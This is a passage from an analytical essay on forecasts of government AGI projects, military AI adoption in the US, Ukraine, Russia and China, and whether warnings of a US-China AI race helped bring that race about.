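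More recent forecasters, writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), expected private control to end. AGI means AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people can. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no startup could be trusted to protect AGI from Chinese spies or to decide how to use it. He thought the government might draw the companies into a joint project through contracts, much as it works with Lockheed Martin, without having to nationalise them.

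Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. They presented it as one plausible path and were unsure of the dates, so being wrong about the timing by a month matters less than being wrong about the direction of events. In the story, both governments take more control as AI begins to speed up AI research.

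| Claim | Date | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China brings its leading companies' AI research together under state direction (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| The Pentagon begins to contract directly with the leading American company (*AI 2027*) | Late 2026 | Happened in mid-2025 |
| China steals the leading American model (*AI 2027*) | Early 2027 | Date still ahead |
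| The White House considers handing rival companies' computing power to the leader (*AI 2027*) | August 2027 | Date still ahead |
| AGI arrives (Aschenbrenner) | 2027 | Date still ahead |
| A government AGI project begins (Aschenbrenner) | 2027 or 2028 | Dates still ahead |

The story has so far been wrong about the direction of change in China. In it, a single group uses nearly half of the country's AI computing power by mid-2026, which would be hard to hide. Late that year, Chinese companies were still competing with one another and giving away their models. The Reuters documents show the government encouraging distillation but not instructing companies to distil American models.

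In *AI 2027*, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act in August 2027 to concentrate computing power. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the same law a year and a half earlier, in February 2026, but only to get two contract terms removed, and he did not carry out the threat.

In most other ways, the United States is far from having a government AGI project. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, but the leading companies still decide what to train and pay for it themselves. The administration's main agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Pentagon still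 listed Anthropic as a security risk when the company made this agreement with the White House.

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, and much could change in two years. The theft of an important model or a serious attack using AI could quickly change opinion in Washington. The data centres in the Pentagon's proposed AI arsenal would also make a government project easier, if Congress paid for them. But "some form of" is loose enough that a determined supporter could apply it to the existing contracts. A fairer test would be whether a government agency decides how companies train the most capable American model and who may use it.

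In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage by its rivals. Those rivals might start by spying, then covertly damage the project, then attack its computers openly, and in the worst case bomb its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. The three men called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers.

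No public evidence shows that a great power has sabotaged another's AI project. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, since a good saboteur would make the damage look like an ordinary fault, and the victim might keep quiet. The deterrent also depends on each side noticing in time that the other is getting ahead. Horowitz doubted that states could see this clearly, because software progress is much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier.

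China has less reason to sabotage American models while it can copy much of what they do within months. That could change if an American laboratory stopped selling its best model and began using it to build better ones in secret. Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country could make its lead permanent before others caught up. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of even a few months could be decisive once AI was doing the research. The record to late 2026 fits Horowitz's view better, but Aschenbrenner was writing about a stage that he expected to begin around 2027.

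## Why adoption was fast in some places and slow in others

Between 2023 and late 2026, armed forces adopted software that helps staff handle data much faster than they adopted machines that act on their own. More than half of the Pentagon's workforce had tried GenAI.mil within ten months of its opening, and Maven reached every American combatant command, while Replicator delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Countries fighting for survival also moved faster than countries at peace. Steckler reports that Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system before the 2022 invasion, and has since done it in as little as two weeks.

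The gap in adoption between software and machines comes partly from how people count it. An officer who has used Gemini once to shorten an email counts as a user of military AI, while a drone counts only after a unit has received it. But the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

### Money and organisational change

One of the best-known explanations is the adoption-capacity theory in Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argued that once a state knows about a new way of fighting, adoption depends mostly on the cost and on how much the armed forces must change their recruiting, training and operations. He studied battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. Expensive innovations favour rich states. Innovations that require major reorganisation can favour smaller and more flexible groups, because the bureaucracies of rich states struggle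 to change.

The theory explains much of the American record. No unit had to reorganise to use GenAI.mil. Some drones are cheap by Pentagon standards, but using them in large numbers requires new jobs, training ranges, a supply of batteries and rules for sharing the airspace with helicopters and artillery. Ukraine made these changes sooner than the United States, with far less money.

An organisation's flexibility is hard to measure, however. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected that Horowitz had used the age of terrorist groups as his measure, and argued that size would be better. The same problem arises with armies. If the only evidence that an army is flexible is that it adopted drones quickly, its case can't be used to test the theory.

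Ukraine's experience also suggests that the theory needs a third factor: how badly an army needs the innovation. According to an analyst Steckler interviewed, people at the highest levels in Ukraine first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. They gave in when frontline units demanded them. The organisation had changed little, but it had started to lose territory by refusing the drones. Russia's army is larger and not known for flexibility, yet it was the first to use fibre-optic drones in large numbers.

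### The slow spread of general-purpose technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that broad use of a technology, or diffusion, matters more than inventing it. In his testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), he distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity for diffusion. He said that China, judged by diffusion, is "far from being a science and technology superpower".

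*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the idea to war. It compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has a wide range of uses, and brings its main benefits only after other things change around it. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. American factories did not do this widely until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

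Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. The British fleet had radio in 1900 but only a patchy worldwide network by 1914. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority because it meant captains could receive orders at sea.

Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Their main test is Russia before the First World War. The Russian military paid for electrical research and trained scientists, but the country had no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured 100,000 men, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt them. Russia was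 much closer to Britain in submarines, which need a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness probably doesn't explain its failure in electrical technology. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that this is only one case.

They also disagree with a scenario in Horowitz's 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, in which commercial AI spreads quickly and narrows the gaps between armed forces. Both sides may be right, because they measure different things. A Chinese company can match an American model within months, but an army may need years to reorganise around it. Ding and Dafoe would not count the purchase of a single dynamo as diffusion, and by that standard much of the activity on GenAI.mil would not count either.

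Ukraine is harder to reconcile with Ding and Dafoe's argument. It has none of the leading AI companies and imports its chips and many of its drone parts, yet it spread terminal guidance faster than the United States did. They could reply that terminal guidance is a single application, and Russia was also good at a single application of electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877.

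That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test any time soon. In the ChinaFile interview *US May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, Ding described a process that would take decades. Neural networks clearly overtook other image-recognition methods in 2012. If AI takes as long from then to have its full effect as electricity did in American factories, that effect will arrive in the 2050s, and no event between 2023 and 2026 could refute the forecast.

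### Data and judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, explain why AI suits some military tasks better than others. According to a Georgia Tech summary, they divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as identifying an object in a blurred image. Judgment means deciding what matters. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

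Machine learning has made prediction easier. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and that both may be scarcer in war. Enemies hide and lie, which makes the data less reliable. Politicians, allies and branches of the armed forces disagree about what a war is for, so nobody can give the software a settled goal.

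Lindsay developed the argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, using eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had proposed for tasks that suit machine learning:

- The task has well-defined inputs and outputs.
- Large sets of examples exist, or someone can create them.
- Goals are clear, and so is the feedback on results.
- The task needs no long reasoning that depends on common sense.
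- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Some errors are tolerable.
- The task does not change quickly.
- It needs no physical skill or mobility.

Lindsay found that war makes each of these conditions harder to meet, except perhaps the tolerance for errors. Commanders accept that some bombs will miss, but they accept much less error in a hostage rescue. He concluded in 2023 that AI had better prospects in logistics, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis, which resemble civilian work, than in combat.

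This forecast matches what happened. GenAI.mil is used mostly for administration, and Maven began as intelligence analysis. Terminal guidance also fits, although it happens in combat, because the software only has to keep a chosen object in view for a few seconds and the result is obvious. Shortages of data have also slowed the Pentagon. In 2024 the manager of an Army programme to supply AI said the service's data were unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". A Navy technology officer said the service was capturing only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced.

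Lindsay's argument works less well for a long war. He drew on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile defences. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable only after programmers have fixed it in the field, and that a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave them no time to do so. Ukrainian developers have had more than four years to fix theirs. They work close to the units that use their software and update it under fire, and a fairly static front has given them a lot of footage of the same kinds of target. The data they got from the war helps explain why countries at war moved faster. But their experience may be a poor guide to the first weeks of a war over Taiwan, because nobody has such footage for that war.

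Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect AI to make people more important in war. The evidence is mixed. In the Army's exercises with Maven, each of the 20 or so people in the targeting cell had more influence, but the software replaced a lot of labour.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to adoption in the US military into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main case. He also considers what would happen to these obstacles in a total war with an equally strong opponent, such as China.

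| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | An AI surveillance camera failed to detect marines who hid in cardboard boxes or posed as trees | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with an unsuitable drone for about a decade | Would cause trouble early on, then give way |
| Bureaucratic | Two separate offices managed Replicator's Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the munition | Would mostly fall |
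| Political | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, an old surveillance drone | Would be among the first to fall |
| Industrial | One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because weapons can't contain Chinese parts | Output would rise, but labour costs and shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips would remain |
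| Testing | The Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, first flew in 2013 and was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Would speed up, though systems would still have to be safe enough to use |
| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat | Would remain difficult, however urgent the war |
| Oversight | Pilots recall waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some steps would speed up, but commanders would keep the power to approve attacks |

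Steckler's cultural example comes from his own squadron. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force flew Apaches together with drones, and its commander said this raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In the mid-2010s the Army began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could, and the helicopter crews were too busy to deal with its faults. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. In 2024, months after announcing that the programme would end, the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing. It kept the programme until 2025.

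The Army thus made two opposite mistakes. It was reluctant to change how it fought, and once it had chosen a change, it would not admit that the change had failed. The second mistake is easier to make in peacetime, when it doesn't lead to a lost battle. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler about a different approach: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Steckler's estimates are informed judgments, and nobody can check them without a major war. The history he cites is mixed. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but by then it had spent two years supporting the Allies and preparing. In Iraq, American troops waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, even though they were asking for them urgently and dying without them. A war the country could lose without grave harm may not remove many barriers. This would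 explain why the war with Iran sped up the use of Maven, but ordinary American units still did not get thousands of autonomous drones.

Steckler would keep some barriers to adoption. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its weapons-testing office. Steckler argues that such cuts could slow adoption, because soldiers avoid equipment they don't trust. In Vietnam, the Pentagon rushed the M-16 rifle into service, and marines had to rely on a weapon that often failed.

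### Procurement in Russia, China and the West

Ruzic, writing for the US Army War College, attributes the difference in speed to how armed forces buy weapons. Western governments put legal compliance and low risk first, and typically take five to ten years to turn a concept into a working system. Russia tests weapons in battle. When operators of the Lancet munition report a problem, its manufacturer responds within weeks, though this approach makes the weapon somewhat less reliable. China, in his account, combines the strengths of the Western and Russian approaches.

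Ruzic treats Ukraine as a wartime system rather than a fourth model. Charities raise money and meet a unit's needs within days, and the government programme Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Small companies, volunteer engineers and soldiers work as one group. He thinks other countries can borrow parts of this, such as sending engineers to work with units, but cannot copy the whole system without a comparable war.

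He wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect. In his example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one target costs a tenth as much. That assumes the munition always hits. If only one in four hit, each target would cost $120,000, which is still cheaper. The comparison leaves out the cost of the Reaper's missiles and of the reconnaissance drones that find targets for the munition. It also leaves out the value of the surveillance a Reaper does when it isn't attacking.

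Ruzic mainly argues that constraints, such as the sanctions on Russia, force armies to make better choices. But Western governments have sanctioned Russia since 2014, and its Uran-9 ground robot still did badly in Syria, while its first armed drone entered service only in late 2020. Lancet development sped up after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The need to win a war seems to have mattered more than scarcity. Ruzic also presents Replicator as a model of fast delivery, although it missed its deadline.

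Ruzic's account of China conflicts with Ding's research. In a working paper, Ding measured how far each country's military and civilian sectors share research, know-how, facilities and investment, and found China significantly behind the United States. Chinese specialists' doubts about the PLA's data and networks also weigh against Ruzic's account. But neither account has been tested in a major war.

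### Whether the barriers are choices

The events of 2026 also support a more optimistic view, that most of these barriers are choices leaders can reverse. Ruzic makes a similar argument, saying that his reforms depend on leaders' will rather than on new laws or larger budgets. The Pentagon has abolished its slow system for approving what the armed services wanted to buy. It has also given single officials control over whole groups of related weapons, which should prevent the split responsibility that hampered Replicator.

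The best example is the LUCAS attack drone. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using the drone in combat against Iran less than a year later.

Better AI models could also lower some barriers. Ukrainian engineers spend hours making new software work with each kind of drone, and AI that writes code could do much of that work. AI could label the Army's scattered data, too. Lindsay's conditions exclude tasks that need common sense and long reasoning, but the models of 2026 are much better at such tasks than those he wrote about in 2023. Steckler himself thinks many technical limits may disappear. He expects that large unmanned aircraft, which can carry powerful computers, will soon be able to fly autonomously.

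The successes so far are weaker evidence than they seem, because they required little reorganisation. LUCAS copies a proven design, Iran's Shahed, and Steckler presents it as a success in low-cost production rather than in autonomy. GenAI.mil and Maven gave better tools to staff in existing offices. Horowitz and Lindsay would both have expected these to spread first. Better models also don't increase the supply of batteries, and the best ones are too large to run on a small drone. An Army history of attempts to reform weapons buying between 1960 and 2009 is subtitled "An Elusive Goal". Leaders could remove this barrier, but they have failed to do so for 50 years, so it is hard to call it just a choice.

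Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between these views over the next few years:

- Reformed and unreformed units: if the barriers are choices, units under the new rules should adopt the same drones much faster than units under the old ones. If better AI is what matters, both should speed up when a better model arrives. If the problem is technical, both should stall at the same point.
- Drones per operator: Ukraine still depends on pilots, and trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. If one person regularly controlled ten attack drones in combat, despite jamming, the main technical barrier would be falling.
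- Adoption without a major war: if ordinary units train often with the small drones that the Pentagon is buying under Drone Dominance, discard the bad ones and change their tactics, peacetime habits are less of an obstacle than Steckler believes. If the drones stay in storage, he is probably right.
- Ukraine after a ceasefire: if its armed forces still approved new systems within weeks once the danger had passed, the speed would come from their institutions. If approval times went back to a year or more, it came from the war.

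## Whether the forecasts encouraged the competition they described

In peacetime, officials have to justify military spending by what they expect rivals to do, and forecasts can give them a reason to spend. An army already losing ground to drones doesn't need a forecast to buy its own. Several people who predicted a contest over military AI also held office, advised governments or invested in AI companies, so their predictions could have helped to cause it.

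### Who made the forecasts

| Forecaster | Before or at the time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Work | Marine officer, Navy under secretary, head of CNAS, deputy defense secretary | Raytheon board, vice chair of NSCAI, think-tank and consulting posts |
| Eric Schmidt | Head of Google | Chair of NSCAI, funder of a policy group, investor in AI and drone companies |
| Greg Allen | At Harvard, writing for the head of IARPA | The Pentagon's Joint AI Center, then CSIS |
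| Michael Horowitz | Professor at the University of Pennsylvania | Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, then Pennsylvania again |
| Paul Scharre | Army Ranger, Pentagon policy official | CNAS |
| Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh | Professors of computer science | Still professors, and campaigners for a treaty |

Robert Work joined the board of Raytheon, which makes missiles, less than a month after he left the Pentagon in July 2017 (Defense News, 2017). He also became a senior counsellor at Telemus Group, a consulting firm (U.S. Naval Institute, *The Honorable Robert O. Work*).

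Schmidt and entities linked to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired NSCAI, according to a CNBC investigation that Newsio (2022) republished. One ethics specialist said he should have disclosed his investments publicly or stopped making them. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules or the law, according to Fudzilla's summary of the investigation. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that sued NSCAI for its records, reported that his ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, while most are no longer than a dozen. After NSCAI closed, Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which a Schmidt fund pays for.

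Alarm about China did not serve all of Schmidt's financial interests. In 2019, while he was warning about Chinese AI, his foundation made a $17 million investment that the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* links to that industry.

The critics had connections to industry too. Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter and gave the institute $10 million that year. His company xAI won a Pentagon agreement ten years later. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

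None of this shows why anyone made a forecast, since people often invest in what they sincerely expect to happen. But the forecasters were less independent of one another than their publications suggest. Robert Work had run CNAS, where Scharre wrote the preface to Elsa Kania's report on the PLA. Kania also wrote with Allen. Jason Matheny headed IARPA when Allen studied AI for it, and he later founded CSET, served on NSCAI and joined the Biden White House. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both CSET and RAND. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which criticises the race story.

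### One phrase, opposite aims

The signatories of the 2015 letter warned of an "AI arms race" to argue for a ban. Three years later Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research, used the same phrase to argue for more money. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that people usually declare an arms race to press for spending, criticise those in office or call for measures to reduce risk.

Companies and officials have also invoked the idea of an AI race in policy debates. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of the military contractor Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Both sides of the debate over chip exports have appealed to the race. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted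 tighter controls so that China would not build powerful AI first. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended sales of advanced chips to Gulf states as necessary "to win the AI race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

The phrase "AI arms race" spread quickly after the letter. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs in November 2018 that a Google search for it had returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and now returned more than 50,000. Google's counts are rough, and articles about AI in general were also increasing.

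In *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues allowed for the growth in AI coverage by measuring how common two kinds of language were as a share of AI articles. They searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for words such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" close to the mention of AI, and separately for the language of the campaign against killer robots. Both shares peaked in 2015, when they were almost equal. By 2020, the language of competition appeared in 1.3 percent of AI articles and the language of killer robots in 0.2 percent.

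Talk of competition was therefore most prominent in 2015, two years before China published its national plan. This finding is less certain than it looks, because the 2015 peak is based on far fewer articles than the 2020 figure, which covers nearly half of all the AI articles, and because the search also counted rivalry between companies. But the later decline of the killer-robots language suggests that the critics had helped to popularise an idea that others then used more.

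An earlier CSET study looked at more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs and sorted uses of the idea of AI competition by purpose. Most writers used it to describe the world. The Americans who used it to urge a change of policy came mainly from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon.

### How a forecast could feed a race

A forecast could feed the competition in four steps:

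1. Officials or experts in one country publish a forecast, or a plan based on one.
2. Analysts in a rival country read it and conclude that their side will fall behind.
3. The rival government starts a programme to match it.
4. Officials in the first country cite that programme as a reason to spend more.

The evidence for the second step is good. Fan (2017), a retired PLA senior colonel, counted hundreds of Chinese papers on the strategy since 2014 in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*. He reported that some writers saw it as a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, some as a hoax to cover American weakness, and some as a real attempt to stay ahead.

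*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* analyses 140 Chinese articles, published between 1988 and 2022, with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Chinese interest was slight until 2015 and then grew rapidly. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. A writer at the state-owned company CETC argued in 2017 that the US Third Offset strategy was meant to widen America's lead, and warned that "being backward means being under the control of others". But the sample leans towards enthusiasts, and publicly available articles don't show what persuaded China's generals.

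It is hard to establish whether American AI plans prompted China's. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI and a research plan, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that AI was becoming American national strategy. China's State Council published its own plan nine months later. Allen and Kania pointed out the resemblance that September in *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), published in Foreign Policy. But Kania also lists Chinese plans that predate the White House documents: one from May 2015 on intelligent manufacturing and robotics, a three-year AI plan from May 2016, and one from August 2016 on big data and robotics. The head of the search company Baidu had been lobbying for a "China Brain" project since 2015. The White House documents probably influenced the wording and ambition of the 2017 plan more than the decision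 to have one.

PLA researchers borrowed American ideas. In several articles they analysed Deep Green, a DARPA project from the 2000s that was meant to predict how a battle would develop and suggest options to the commander. They also adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves each action, and one "on the loop", who only supervises. That distinction also appears in a Chinese patent for controlling several drones. This borrowing does not show that the PLA bought anything it would not have bought anyway.

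The program AlphaGo may have had more influence than any document. According to CNAS (2017), two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that AlphaGo's victories had spurred politicians to invest in AI. This evidence is thin because the newspaper did not name the professors, as Quartz notes, but it agrees with Kania's account of the PLA's seminars on the match. AlphaGo demonstrated what software could do, so it would have impressed Chinese officers even if nobody had predicted a race.

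The fourth step is easy to document. In December 2017 Axios published *China declares AI war with U.S*, though the goals the article reported concerned research and innovation. Schmidt and Work wrote in NSCAI's *Final Report* that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected hundreds of billions more to follow. Work had earlier promoted the strategy that alarmed Chinese officers, and four years after leaving office he cited China's ambitions as a reason to spend.

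The Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but this was much less than he and Schmidt wanted and far below NSCAI's target. The warnings may have had more effect on trade. NSCAI recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and people who had worked at NSCAI or CSET helped to design the export controls of October 2022.

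The Chinese articles respond mostly to official strategies and working technology, which also points to a weakness in the argument that forecasts encouraged the competition. A defense secretary who announces a search for new weapons gives rivals a reason to react, whether or not any scholar has forecast a race. Evidence that American policy influenced China is therefore only indirect evidence that forecasts did.

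### Explanations that need no forecast

The rivalry is older than the forecasts. The first of the 140 Chinese articles, from 1988, urged "some sense of urgency" because of American progress in software for military decisions. *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (Wood, 2016) traces China's modernisation goals to the precision weapons that the United States used against Iraq in 1991. According to The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own ‘Offset’ Strategy?* (2019), Work later described the Third Offset as a response to a Chinese offset strategy. If he was right, it is unclear which side started the competition, and analysts in either country could honestly say that the other did.

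Wood notes that China had already invested in lasers, railguns and quantum computing. Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset*, which introduces Wood's article, describes Chinese and Russian research programmes as responses to the Third Offset strategy. Wood's evidence supports the weaker claim that Chinese planners were watching the strategy closely and adjusting.

Commercial investment also contributed to the competition. China attracted 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, more than the United States, according to Newsweek (2019). Investors hoped to profit from products such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, and the Chinese military could use some of the results. The war in Ukraine explains most of the growth in drones since 2022, and American budget officials cited it when they asked for more.

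These causes would probably have produced a military competition over AI even without forecasts. Forecasts could still have affected its timing and form, for instance by leading officials to treat AI as one contest with a winner rather than as dozens of separate tools. They do not seem to have changed budgets much. After ten years of talk about a race, the only sign of abnormal growth is the Pentagon's 2027 budget request, and Congress has declined to provide most of the AI money in it.

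### Effects on public opinion and policy

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment on the effects of arms-race language, part of a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American adults. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages: that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, that a race could lead to catastrophic war (quoting Elon Musk), or that humanity should use AI for the good of all (quoting Stephen Hawking). Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 percent.

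The nationalist message did not noticeably raise support for spending. But the experiment can't show the effect of the phrase "arms race" by itself, because the people who read no article had also read that a race was beginning and may already have reacted to it.

A Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 addressed the question more directly. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it, but support rose to 53 percent if another country was developing them. Beliefs about a rival can therefore turn minority support into majority support, at least in answer to a hypothetical question. Those beliefs may be exaggerated. While Chinese military writers were worrying about how far behind they were, 52 percent of GovAI survey respondents asked about China rated its AI research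 above average or the best in the world. Of those asked about the United States, 46 percent said the same of American research.

Race language has not fully persuaded Americans. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April 2026 poll, most voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 22 percent considered it not too important, or not at all important, for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

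Evidence that race language has affected Chinese policy is mostly anecdotal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites scholars who think it has influenced China's regulation of AI, although a government that wants economic growth has other reasons to regulate its companies lightly. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. Race language has not prevented diplomacy, however. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that the two governments have announced they will resume official talks on AI.

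### When a true warning does harm

An accurate warning can speed up what it warns of. Schmidt and Work could have been right about China's ambitions and still have given Chinese planners another reason to hurry, just as a newspaper that correctly reports a bank's losses may start a run that makes the bank fail sooner.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the study behind Transformer's account, goes further, calling the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now. This argument is more convincing about AGI than about military AI. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power to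 build it. But thousands of the PLA's procurement requests show that its interest in military AI is real.

Schmidt and Work argued for warning early by citing Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know more. But an early warning also reaches the rival when its plans are least settled, so a mistaken one can do more damage than it would later. Precise wording would reduce the risk. Readers in both countries cannot check a claim that America must win the AI war, but they can check a claim that the PLA wants software to recognise submarines by their sound, and can argue about how to respond.
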